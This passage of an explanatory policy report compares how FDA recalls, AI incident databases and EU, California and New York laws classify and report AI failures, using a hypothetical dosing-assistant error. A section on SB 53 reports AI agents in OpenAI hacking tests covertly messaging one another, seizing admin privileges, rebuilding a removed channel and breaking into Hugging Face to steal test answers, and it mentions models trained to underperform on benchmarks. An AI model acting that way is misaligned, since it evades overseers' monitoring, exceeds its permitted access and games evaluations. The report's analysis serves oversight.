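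Closing a recall is even slower. FDA policy is to close a recall within three months after the manufacturer finishes the work, but 74% took longer. Officials told GAO that because they do not have enough staff, they often skip in-person checks and reviews of manufacturers' progress reports, and concentrate on Class I recalls and the early stages. The office that handles recalls had started hiring three more people and had contracted for a fourth, but a federal hiring freeze in early 2025 stopped the hiring, and the contract was also cancelled.

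The FDA makes the final decision on a recall's class, but has much less control over what the manufacturer does next. FDA officials said they could not legally make a manufacturer adopt their changes to its voluntary recall plan. In one case, the FDA wanted a device removed from use, while the manufacturer proposed rewriting the instructions. The manufacturer agreed to remove it after emails and several teleconferences. When persuasion fails, the FDA can publish its own warning, though some people GAO interviewed said two different messages can confuse patients and hospitals.

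The remedy for a faulty device can come long after the rating, as it did with a silicone breathing tube. In 2022 the FDA wrote to healthcare providers about reports that the tube was not ventilating patients properly. Two days later the manufacturer sent customers a safety notice with new advice on blocked airways, and that September the FDA put the recall in Class I. The manufacturer did not tell customers to stop using the tubes until July 2024, by which time it had received 77 complaints, some about brain injuries and deaths.

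The FDA can also order a recall. It must first find a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, order the manufacturer to stop distribution, and offer a hearing. Congress gave the FDA this power in 1990, and the agency has used it four times, most recently in 1992. The power may have more effect than four uses suggest, since a manufacturer has good reason to act before it receives an order. GAO recommended that the health department, which oversees the FDA, determine whether the agency needs more authority over voluntary recalls. The department said it would consider this.

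### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Several hundred AI-enabled devices are on the US market, many of them programs that help radiologists read scans. In a 2025 research letter in JAMA Health Forum, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 of these devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%. The researchers counted 182 recall events, because some devices had several recalls and one recall can cover several devices.

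Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events, and delays or loss of function for another 44. In 43.4% of cases, the recall came within a year of the FDA clearing the device for sale, about twice the rate for all devices cleared through the same process, called 510(k). That process generally requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and does not require a new trial on patients. A spokesperson for the health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency "is not able to confirm" the figures, although they come from the FDA's public records.

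*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found fewer recalls, 43 among 903 devices, in data up to August 2024. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days.

Both groups looked at whether clinical testing makes a recall less likely. In the data from Ren and colleagues, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices that had no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those that had one. Lee and colleagues found that, after adjusting for other features, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without clinical validation. The evidence is weaker than it looks from these numbers. When Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features, devices missing information about clinical studies had an estimated 1.39 times the recall rate. The plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference.

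Hardware made a clearer difference. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with a physical device, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. Software alone may fail less often. It is also much easier to repair quietly, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their count omits software updates that nobody labelled as recalls. The lower rate may therefore partly reflect fixes that were not counted.

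The causes of AI device recalls look fairly ordinary. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) reports that software design was the stated cause of 42% of the 162 recalls it examined. The figure for all other 510(k) devices was 7%, but most of those are products like catheters and artificial hips. Among devices that involve software, which are a fairer comparison, it was 32%. Manufacturers supply these explanations, and in 23% of the AI recalls the listed cause was only that the manufacturer was still investigating.

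These counts are a poor guide to how dangerous the faults were. Lee and colleagues, for example, do not separate their 182 events by recall class, so a mislabelled scan and a missed tumour could each count as one event.

### Whether the system would suit an AI assistant

Oversight of AI models mostly lacks two things that the FDA has. The first is an outside rater with clinical staff. At the dosage company, an employee would decide how bad the failure was, possibly an engineer who doesn't know which medicines are deadly at ten times the dose. FDA physicians can disagree about harm too, but they don't work for the manufacturer, and they can compare the fault with similar ones in other companies' products.

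The FDA's evaluators also have a defined intended use to work from, so they know what a device is supposed to do and for whom. Under the manual, they check whether an injured patient was following the label. They can then ask whether the fault lay in the device, the directions or the way somebody used it. They also consider known uses outside the label, so a manufacturer cannot dismiss every unexpected use as the patient's mistake. A general-purpose AI assistant has no comparable definition of its intended use, so its maker could call a wrong dose either a serious malfunction or a bad answer to a question the product was never meant to handle.

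This is also why such an assistant is usually not a medical device. US law defines devices largely by their intended use, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and a company that sells one assistant for recipes, computer code and everything else does not normally declare a medical purpose. People ask the assistant 2 million questions a week about doses, but that does not decide whether it is a device. If the company advertised it as a dose calculator, it would be much harder to argue that it is not one. A specialised calculator with a thousand users could therefore be subject to recalls while the assistant is not.

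Copying the recall classes would not be enough to fix this. The FDA's rating depends on someone reporting the fault, and in 96% of recalls the manufacturer reports it. An AI company can change a model on its own servers without customers noticing. An outside rater would need companies to have a reporting duty like the 10-day rule for devices, and a way to find the repairs they don't report.

### The dosage failure as a recall

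If the assistant were a device, the evaluators would record two injuries and a hazard that could be life-threatening. They would probably name small children, the elderly and people with kidney disease as the groups at greatest risk. They would also note that most users could not spot the error, since people who ask for a dose generally do not know the correct one.

The probability is harder to rate because it depends on whether it is measured per question or per wrong answer. A 1 in 12 million chance of a hospital stay per question would count as remote. But for a person who has already received a wrong answer, the chance is about 1 in 120, which is higher than the reported injury rate for Tandem's pumps.

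A committee could reasonably choose Class II if it focused on the rate of 1 in 12 million and on both patients' recovery. Class I seems somewhat more likely, because nobody knows what happened after the other 238 answers, and that would give evaluators who assume a reasonable worst case plenty to worry about. They could have chosen Class I in the first week, before any injury, because the evaluation also covers potential harm.

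The filter that blocks excessive doses would count as the correction, and the company would have 10 working days to report it. Class I recalls can extend to individual users, so the company would probably also have to find and warn the people who received the 240 wrong answers, if its records made this possible.

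## How do AI incident databases rate harm?

The FDA can classify recalls because manufacturers have to report them, but public databases of AI incidents have no mandatory reports to draw on. Small non-profits and volunteers compile most of these databases from news articles, court filings and academic papers, so they miss failures that companies keep quiet. The ratings have no legal force, and no company has to respond to one, but they do affect what people believe about AI harm. The 2026 World Disasters Report and Time magazine have both used data from the main rating project, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

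### From a news article to an incident number

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and the collaborative also searches for incidents itself. Editors decide whether each submission describes an incident. If the harm hasn't happened yet, they file it as an "issue", roughly what the OECD calls a hazard. Each new incident gets a number, which several articles can share. The editors added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, ending with Incident 1618 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

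A small group of people submits most of the articles in the AI Incident Database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, credits 96 named submitters with more than 3,300 reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that a single prolific submitter often supplies many of the articles on an incident. One such submitter told the researchers about stopping the search when new articles added nothing interesting or when time ran out. The number of articles is therefore a poor guide to how serious an incident was, or even to how much press attention it got.

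Severity ratings come from outside groups, which apply their own taxonomies (classification schemes) to the editors' entries.

### CSET's two taxonomies

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, made the first serious attempt in 2021. Two annotators classified each of 100 incidents independently. Colleagues then reviewed their work and checked a random selection again before publication. One field recorded the overall severity of harm, with the definitions and counts that the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page gives:

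| Level | What belongs there | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor inconvenience or expense, easy to remedy | 46 |
| Minor | Limited damage to property, social stability, politics or civil liberties | 19 |
| Moderate | Injuries but no deaths, or a material effect on money, property, politics or civil liberties | 12 |
| Severe | A few deaths or grave injuries, or significant regional or national disruption | 6 |
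| Critical | Many deaths, or serious national or global disruption | 1 at most |
| Unclear | | 16 |

The annotators recorded deaths in eight of these incidents. Under the definitions, any death is Severe or above, but at most seven incidents can have received those ratings, so at least one fatal incident was rated lower or not at all. Perhaps the annotators doubted that the AI system had caused the death.

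Every level from Minor upwards also covers harm that nearly happened, so the level alone doesn't show whether harm occurred. A driverless car that almost killed a pedestrian would be rated Severe, the same as one that did. The annotators counted 15 near misses and 41 cases of actual harm, and could not tell which the other 44 were.

CSET separated the two in its next version. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) requires a clear chain of events from the AI system's behaviour to the harm. The 2017 crash of a driverless metro train into a wall in Delhi does not count, because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check. The death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018 does count, because the car's model struggled to recognise a jaywalker as a pedestrian.

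The new taxonomy's "tangible harm level" field records whether harm happened, nearly happened or could happen, but not how severe it was. A scraped knee and a death would get the same level. The framework left severity and spread to future versions, and the annotators' experience suggests why it was hard to go further. They agreed most about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one case, an AI camera at a Scottish football match kept following the referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people might call that a disappointment for the fans, while others might say the referee suffered emotional distress.

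By the time of the review by Paeth and colleagues, CSET's annotators had used the second taxonomy to classify 214 of the more than 750 incidents in the database. This careful human work was already falling behind, and the database later doubled in size.

### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker has classified 1,600 incidents using a large language model instead of human annotators, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. Arcola AI built and runs the software. The tracker uses articles already in the AI Incident Database, so it adds ratings but no new incidents.

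*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the original tool used a model to rate harm. The model first read the articles about an incident, summarised it and listed the reported harms. In a separate step, it rated the severity of each harm from that list alone. Mylius left out the articles' commentary at this stage because it had led to wrong ratings. The tool also stored a short justification for every decision, so anyone who doubts a rating can see the reasoning given for it.

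The scale has 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. Ten derive from CSET's work. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or can find out) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

Saeri and colleagues gave their experts a version of the ten-category scale, with the anchors for physical harm and financial loss that the first section sets out. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the university, published the rest of that version. Three of the other categories have these anchors:

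| Level | Privacy | Infrastructure | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | No breach, or a contained breach of basic data | At most a brief, local disruption | At most minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | Moderate to significant local disruption | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3 Substantial | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people | Disruption across a region, or failure of a critical service | Systematic voter suppression |
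| 4 Severe | Data on more than 1 million people | Regional to national collapse | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Total surveillance state | Continental to global collapse | Global democratic collapse |

The privacy column is the easiest to apply, at least up to level 4, because a rater can count the people affected. The property column similarly uses sums of money. Other columns depend on adjectives, so two careful raters could easily choose different levels. For human and civil rights, level 2 is "significant to severe" restrictions affecting thousands of people, and level 3 is "major to widespread" violations, also affecting thousands.

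The scale labels election interference "Minor", the same label it gives a broken leg. Mylius, like Saeri and colleagues, cautions that levels may not match across categories, but the tracker's charts can sort incidents by their highest rating in any category, which still compares ratings across categories. Using the highest rating also means that harm in several categories cannot add up. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found this gap when they applied the scale to real incidents.

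### How the ratings spread over the levels

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* analyses an export of the tracker's data from 10 June 2026, with 1,498 incidents and the original ten categories. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) are at level 1 and ten are at level 5. Ten is surprisingly many if level 5 means a loss of $100 billion or more. Some could be stock market crashes involving trading algorithms, which Hoffmann and Frase give as an example of financial harm, and others could be mistakes by the model.

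The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports just one incident rated above Negligible for direct environmental damage. Ratings are higher for toxic and malicious content, where the share of incidents rated Negligible has fallen each year for seven years.

A rating of 1 (Negligible) can mean that the harm was trivial, that there was no harm of that type, or that the article didn't mention any. Most incidents involve only a few kinds of harm, so most of an incident's ratings will be 1 however severe it was. A large number of 1s is therefore weak evidence that AI incidents are usually mild. The export also contains zeros, which *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* treats as no recorded harm.

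In the tracker's entries from 2018, an incident that hurt warehouse workers has a direct rating of 2, and an air disaster that killed passengers and crew has a 4.

### Direct, indirect and inferred harm

Each category in the export has three ratings. The direct rating covers harm the incident itself caused. The indirect rating covers secondary harm, such as the income someone loses after an injury. The inferred rating is the model's estimate of other harm the description suggests, even if no article reported it.

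Averaging the three ratings would mix recorded facts with guesses. Suppose one incident is rated 4, 1 and 1 for direct, indirect and inferred physical harm, and another is rated 1, 1 and 4. Both average 2, or "Minor", even though articles reported mass casualties in the first. Articles about the second reported nobody seriously hurt, but the model inferred that many people might have been. The average wouldn't help someone investigating deaths find the first incident, or help someone looking for harm that journalists had missed find the second.

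The loss also appears across the whole dataset. *AI Harmonics* (2025) proposes a score that uses only the order of severity levels. A higher score means a category's ratings are nearer the top of the scale. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* applies this score to the tracker, and financial harm ranks fourth of the ten categories on direct ratings, fifth on indirect ratings and first on inferred ones. The model evidently inferred a good deal of financial harm that the articles did not record, and a single merged score would hide that.

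The paper then combines the three ratings using an index of how unevenly incidents are distributed over the levels, rather than an average. Environmental harm ranks first on this index because almost every incident is rated Negligible for it. The paper suggests that the leading categories may deserve closer examination, but cautions that a high value does not by itself mean greater severity. A regulator who used the ranking as a list of priorities would start with the kind of harm that appears least often in the tracker.

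### What the tracker's makers say about its limits

The MIT AI Risk Initiative calls the patterns in its data "indicative" and advises users to confirm them by other means. It warns that the articles vary in quality and detail, that voluntary reporting biases the sample, and that the model still gets some incidents wrong. In 2025, Mylius estimated from spot checks that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two levels in about 20% of incidents. The initiative now says the model agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, though a full validation study is still to come. The scale also leaves out diffuse harm that builds up over many events.

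The initiative plans to run every incident through the pipeline again, with a newer model and revised instructions. Ratings could then change even if no one has learned anything new about the incidents. Rerunning the pipeline is sensible if the new model is better, but researchers comparing this year's figures with last year's will need to know which version of the pipeline produced each set.

### Uncertain causes and uncertain extent

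Paeth and colleagues, who include editors of the AI Incident Database, reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty is unavoidable. They often could not establish what the AI system was, how many people it had harmed, or whether the harm would have happened without it. A better model cannot recover such facts if nobody recorded them, and sometimes there is no way to find out what would have happened if the system had behaved differently.

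In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The incident has no definite beginning, because it is unclear when officials started using the faulty parts of the system. It has no clear end either, because many children went into foster care and their families had severe debts. An incident database editor can record the scandal as one enormous incident or thousands of smaller ones. If the severity scale is based on how many people were harmed, that choice could change the rating by a level or more, although the harm to each family would be the same.

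The problem is worse for chatbots because they have millions of users, so even a small chance of a false answer can affect thousands of people in nearly the same way. The database's editors have proposed treating such cases as "variants" of one incident if the cause, the system and the harm are similar. This keeps the list manageable, but somebody still has to add up the harm from the variants before rating the incident.

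Paeth and colleagues do not think compulsory reporting would remove all the uncertainty about incidents. A developer knows more than a journalist, but its logs may not record what the system did, or someone may have destroyed them. They prefer to make the uncertainty visible. The database's taxonomy of technical causes of failure labels each finding "known" or "potential" and includes the passage that supports it. Editors can upgrade a finding when better evidence arrives. The MIT tracker also records confidence ratings and notes missing information, but a chart of severity levels does not distinguish a well-documented 3 from a doubtful one.

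### The OECD's monitor and AIAAIC

Two other databases cover much of the same material: the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), an independent repository. According to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), human reviewers check entries in both AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, while the OECD's monitor selects its entries automatically.

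All three databases have taxonomies that sort incidents by type of harm. For severity, the OECD has Perset and Aranda's ranking of incidents, serious incidents and disasters, which is much coarser than the MIT scale and has no numbers attached. AIAAIC's taxonomy describes only the kind of harm, so researchers generally have to judge its severity for themselves.

Li and colleagues rated the harm in 499 incidents from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. If an incident involved more than two harms, they kept the two most severe, based on how many people were affected and how bad the harm could be. If the reports didn't establish whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed the worst case. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down. Nobody knew whether the dog might have recovered, so the researchers assumed that the decision was wrong and that the owner suffered greatly.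 The MIT pipeline would probably give this case a low direct rating and a higher inferred one.

AIAAIC defines an incident as a "sudden" event, which makes gradual harm hard to include. Its coverage is also uneven. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 46.9% of its incidents were in the United States and 5.9% in China. The paper argues that people's views can influence which incidents they submit and how harmful they consider them, and recommends regular audits of the databases.

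### What reaches the press

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes several filters that a harm must pass before anyone can rate it. Somebody must recognise that an AI system was involved, and word of the harm must reach a person who will report it. The biases at each stage multiply. If each of four filters let through half of the harms that reached it, only one in 16 would enter the database.

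Dramatic harm to one articulate English speaker easily gets into an incident database, as does a fatal crash that a regulator investigates. The paper contrasts these with a credit-scoring model that penalises applicants from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist notices, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern. The harm is never rated, though it might well deserve a 3 on the MIT scale.

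In March 2023, more than 99% of the reports in the AI Incident Database were in English, according to Hoffmann and Frase. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares incidents with companies' financial filings, warns that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI firms. A well-known company may therefore have more recorded incidents than an obscure one partly because reporters watch it more closely.

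Press coverage also determines what a rater knows about an incident. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children and found that every account came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none from a child. If an article leaves out how badly someone was hurt, the model has no injury to rate and can give the incident a 1.

Trends in severity are hard to interpret. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the number of incidents with moderate or high ratings in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. AI systems may have become more harmful per use, people may have used them more, or journalists may have become more interested in covering incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* points out that raw counts mix all three. Separating them requires figures on how much people use each system,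 which mostly only the companies have.

### The dosage failure in the databases

The dosage failure would enter the AI Incident Database only if somebody made it public. Suppose one patient's family tells a newspaper, which reports both hospital stays and gets the company to admit to 240 wrong answers. The tracker would then probably rate direct physical harm at 2, the same as on the experts' scale. Financial loss would be 1 if the hospital bills were under $10,000 and 2 if they were higher. Most other categories would be 1. The inferred rating for physical harm might reach 3 if the model's estimate included a death among the other 238 people that nobody had linked to a wrong answer.

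If the newspaper had found the wrong answers but neither patient, the rating for direct physical harm would fall to 1. Under CSET's first taxonomy, the full story would be at least Moderate because two people were in hospital, and Severe if the annotators thought either patient had come close to dying.

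## Which AI failures does the law treat as serious, and who has to say so?

The law can require a company to report an AI failure, whereas the company is free to ignore its rating in a public database. The duty to report applies only if the failure fits the law's definition, and in the EU, California and New York, the company that built the system decides first whether it does. In the EU, harm to one person can be enough, while California's law mostly covers mass deaths, stolen models and systems that escape control.

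### The EU's four kinds of serious incident

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines a serious incident in Article 3(49). It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, "directly or indirectly", to any of these outcomes:

- somebody's death, or serious damage to their health
- disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
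- serious harm to property or the environment

The outcomes on the list are unranked. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) points out that the word "any" makes one outcome enough, wherever it appears. The reporting deadlines differ, but they don't follow severity very closely. A company has 2 days to report a disruption of infrastructure and 10 days to report a death. That makes sense if the deadlines reflect how urgently an authority must act, since a failure in a power grid may still be spreading.

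Three of the four outcomes depend on the word "serious", which the Act does not define. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), industry has widely criticised the definition of a serious incident for its vague terms. Draft guidance from the European Commission fills some of the gaps. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), reports that the criteria for property damage include the significance of the property and whether the damage is permanent, while those for environmental harm draw on existing EU directives, which presume irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems.

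The outcome on fundamental rights is harder to apply. Gomez and colleagues explain that a developer would have to list every relevant obligation, work out what would breach each one, and then look for signs of a breach in its own data. A recruitment tool that ranks women too low may break equality law, but its logs contain only scores.

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission opened a consultation on its draft on 26 September, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). One aim of the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. However, Gomez and colleagues read all four outcomes as requiring harm that has already happened, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. On that reading, a warning may come early enough to protect others,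 but usually after someone has been hurt.

### How reporting works under Article 73

The reporting duty in Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, credit scoring, and regulated products such as medical devices.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. The final deadlines run from the day the provider, or in some cases the deployer (the organisation using the system), becomes aware of the incident, so the provider cannot wait for an investigation to finish. It can send an incomplete report first and a full one later.

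The provider sends the report to the market surveillance authority, the national product safety regulator, in the country where the incident occurred. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could obscure the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which under EU product law can include a recall, and must notify the Commission immediately.

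The starting date in *Article 73* is 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under that timetable, the article would apply to very little in December 2026.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act calls these models "with systemic risk" and presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

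Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as something an AI *system* does, but Article 55 requires the maker of a *model* to report it. Another company may have built the model into its own product, so the model's maker might never see the conversation that hurt somebody.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns "without undue delay" into deadlines. Companies sign it voluntarily as a way to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory must send its first report within these limits:

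| What happened | Deadline after learning of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The Code's cybersecurity category has no counterpart in Article 3(49). Under this category, the theft of a model's weights can be reportable before anybody uses the stolen model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

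The dosage failure would probably not come under Article 73, because the assistant is not a medical device and answering health questions for the public is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the assistant were classed as a device, Article 73 would require reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, and the company would report the injuries under the EU's device regulations instead.

Article 55 is more likely to require a report. If the assistant runs on a model with systemic risk, the model's maker would have to decide whether two hospital stays are serious harm to health. The EU's medical device regulation treats a condition that requires hospital treatment as a serious deterioration in health, even if the patient recovers. Under that definition, a company that had signed the Code would have 15 days to report after learning that its model was involved. The other 238 wrong answers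 would not have to be reported on their own, because nobody knows of any harm from them.

### California's critical safety incidents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report "critical safety incidents". Sidhu and colleagues quote the four kinds, and only one of them can apply before anyone suffers harm:

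| Critical safety incident | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Yes |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring | No, but the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk |

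If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the developer does not have to report the theft in California, though it might have to within five days under the EU's Code. The California rule is hard to apply even when harm does follow, because the developer can see that the weights were copied but not what the thief does with them on somebody else's computers.

Catastrophic risk has a definition of its own. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

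- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

These numbers are easier to apply than the EU's "serious", but they leave out a wide range of smaller failures. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm without reaching either figure. The EU's own rules for the financial sector are a possible middle course, with several lower triggers for computer failures, including those that affect more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, or last more than 24 hours.

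### Applying California's definition to a real breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, says agents in separate tests of hacking ability had been leaving one another messages since May. Some gained administrator privileges on OpenAI's internal systems and caused an outage. OpenAI removed their message board, but within days the agents had found a way to build another. They then reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test.

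SB 53 counts this as a loss of control only if it caused death or bodily injury, and the published accounts mention neither, though most people would still call it one. The deception category fits better, but it raises three difficult questions. Was it deceptive to send messages through a channel that OpenAI did not know about, or only unauthorised? Does a test of hacking ability count as an evaluation designed to elicit the deception, which SB 53 excludes? Did the agents' behaviour materially increase the risk of a catastrophe?

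A careful lawyer could argue either side of each question. OpenAI's lawyers would answer them first, using logs that nobody outside the company had seen. For a critical safety incident, the contents list of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* puts detection and triage first, then investigation and response, and external reporting last.

The dosage failure is much easier to classify. Nobody stole the weights, the model didn't deceive its developer, and a wrong answer to an ordinary question is hardly a loss of control. Two injuries are far below the threshold of 50. Even if all 240 people had died, the failure would probably not count as a catastrophic risk, because the assistant did not help with a weapon or evade control, and a mistaken dose is not murder. A lawyer could also dispute whether 240 separate conversations over twelve weeks were a "single incident".

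### New York and other states

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) originally set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues report that the amended law instead adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the dosage failure would be classified the same way in both states. New York's reporting deadline is shorter, at 72 hours. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

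Illinois has also enacted incident reporting for frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state. This is clearest in New York, where any meaning California settles on for "loss of control" or "deceptive techniques" would be an obvious starting point.

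Congress could still replace the state laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that a draft bill under negotiation in the Senate in September would override them, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block models it considered unsafe.

### Correcting a wrong classification

A regulator can punish a company that fails to report, but first it has to find out that there was something to report.

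| Law | Who classifies first | Who receives the report | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Provider of the high-risk system | National market surveillance authority | Investigate the system and order a correction, withdrawal or recall |
| EU, Article 55 | Provider of the general-purpose model | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Demand information, test the model, restrict or recall it, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
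| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

The EU has the strongest formal powers. The AI Office can test a model itself, so it does not have to accept the provider's account of what went wrong. But the Commission has only been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

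California's Office of Emergency Services is in a weaker position, because SB 53 gives it no power to search a developer's logs or reclassify an incident. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a large developer (one with revenue above $500 million). The office can still learn of incidents that a developer doesn't report, because members of the public can report them directly and the law protects certain employees who disclose a catastrophic danger. But an employee who reported a failure like the dosage error as a critical safety incident would achieve nothing, because the company would be right that it isn't one.

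It is too early to judge how often companies get the classification wrong. SB 53 requires the office to publish anonymised totals every year, but only from 1 January 2027. *Article 73* requires national authorities to tell the Commission about every serious incident, but does not require anyone to publish a count. Even a good count would be hard to interpret, because a year with no reports in California would mean either that no critical safety incidents had occurred or that developers had decided theirs did not qualify.

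In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the regulation of AI. The list begins with the need to define harms and acceptable risks, and a reporting law would have to define both before a company could apply it.

### The White House framework

The US government has begun to make some classifications of its own, but they cover models before release rather than failures afterwards. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, established classified benchmarks for deciding which models are "covered frontier models" and told agencies to develop a voluntary review (Coleman, 2026, *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, decides which models are covered.

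Officials briefed the major AI companies on the finished framework on 4 August and said they would not publish it. A developer can submit a model for up to 30 days of government review before release. The Center for AI Safety describes this as a review of the model's cybersecurity capabilities. Reports quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) suggest that the framework covers only models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined.

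The government could reasonably keep part of such a test secret. An attacker could learn from a published benchmark which abilities worry the government, and a developer could train a model to do badly on it. These are much stronger reasons to withhold the test questions than to withhold the threshold or the names of the officials who apply it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that favours stronger rules, objected that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only companies can read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a sceptic of AI regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

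The framework initially did not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. That left out the Chinese models that Washington worries about most, according to Nolan. The Center for AI Safety reported that by mid-August the White House was planning to include open-weight models once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

This review would not catch the dosage assistant's misplaced decimal points, because it tests for cybersecurity capabilities. Even if it also covered dosage errors, 30 days of testing could easily miss one that occurs in 1 answer out of 100,000.

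### A common hazard scale

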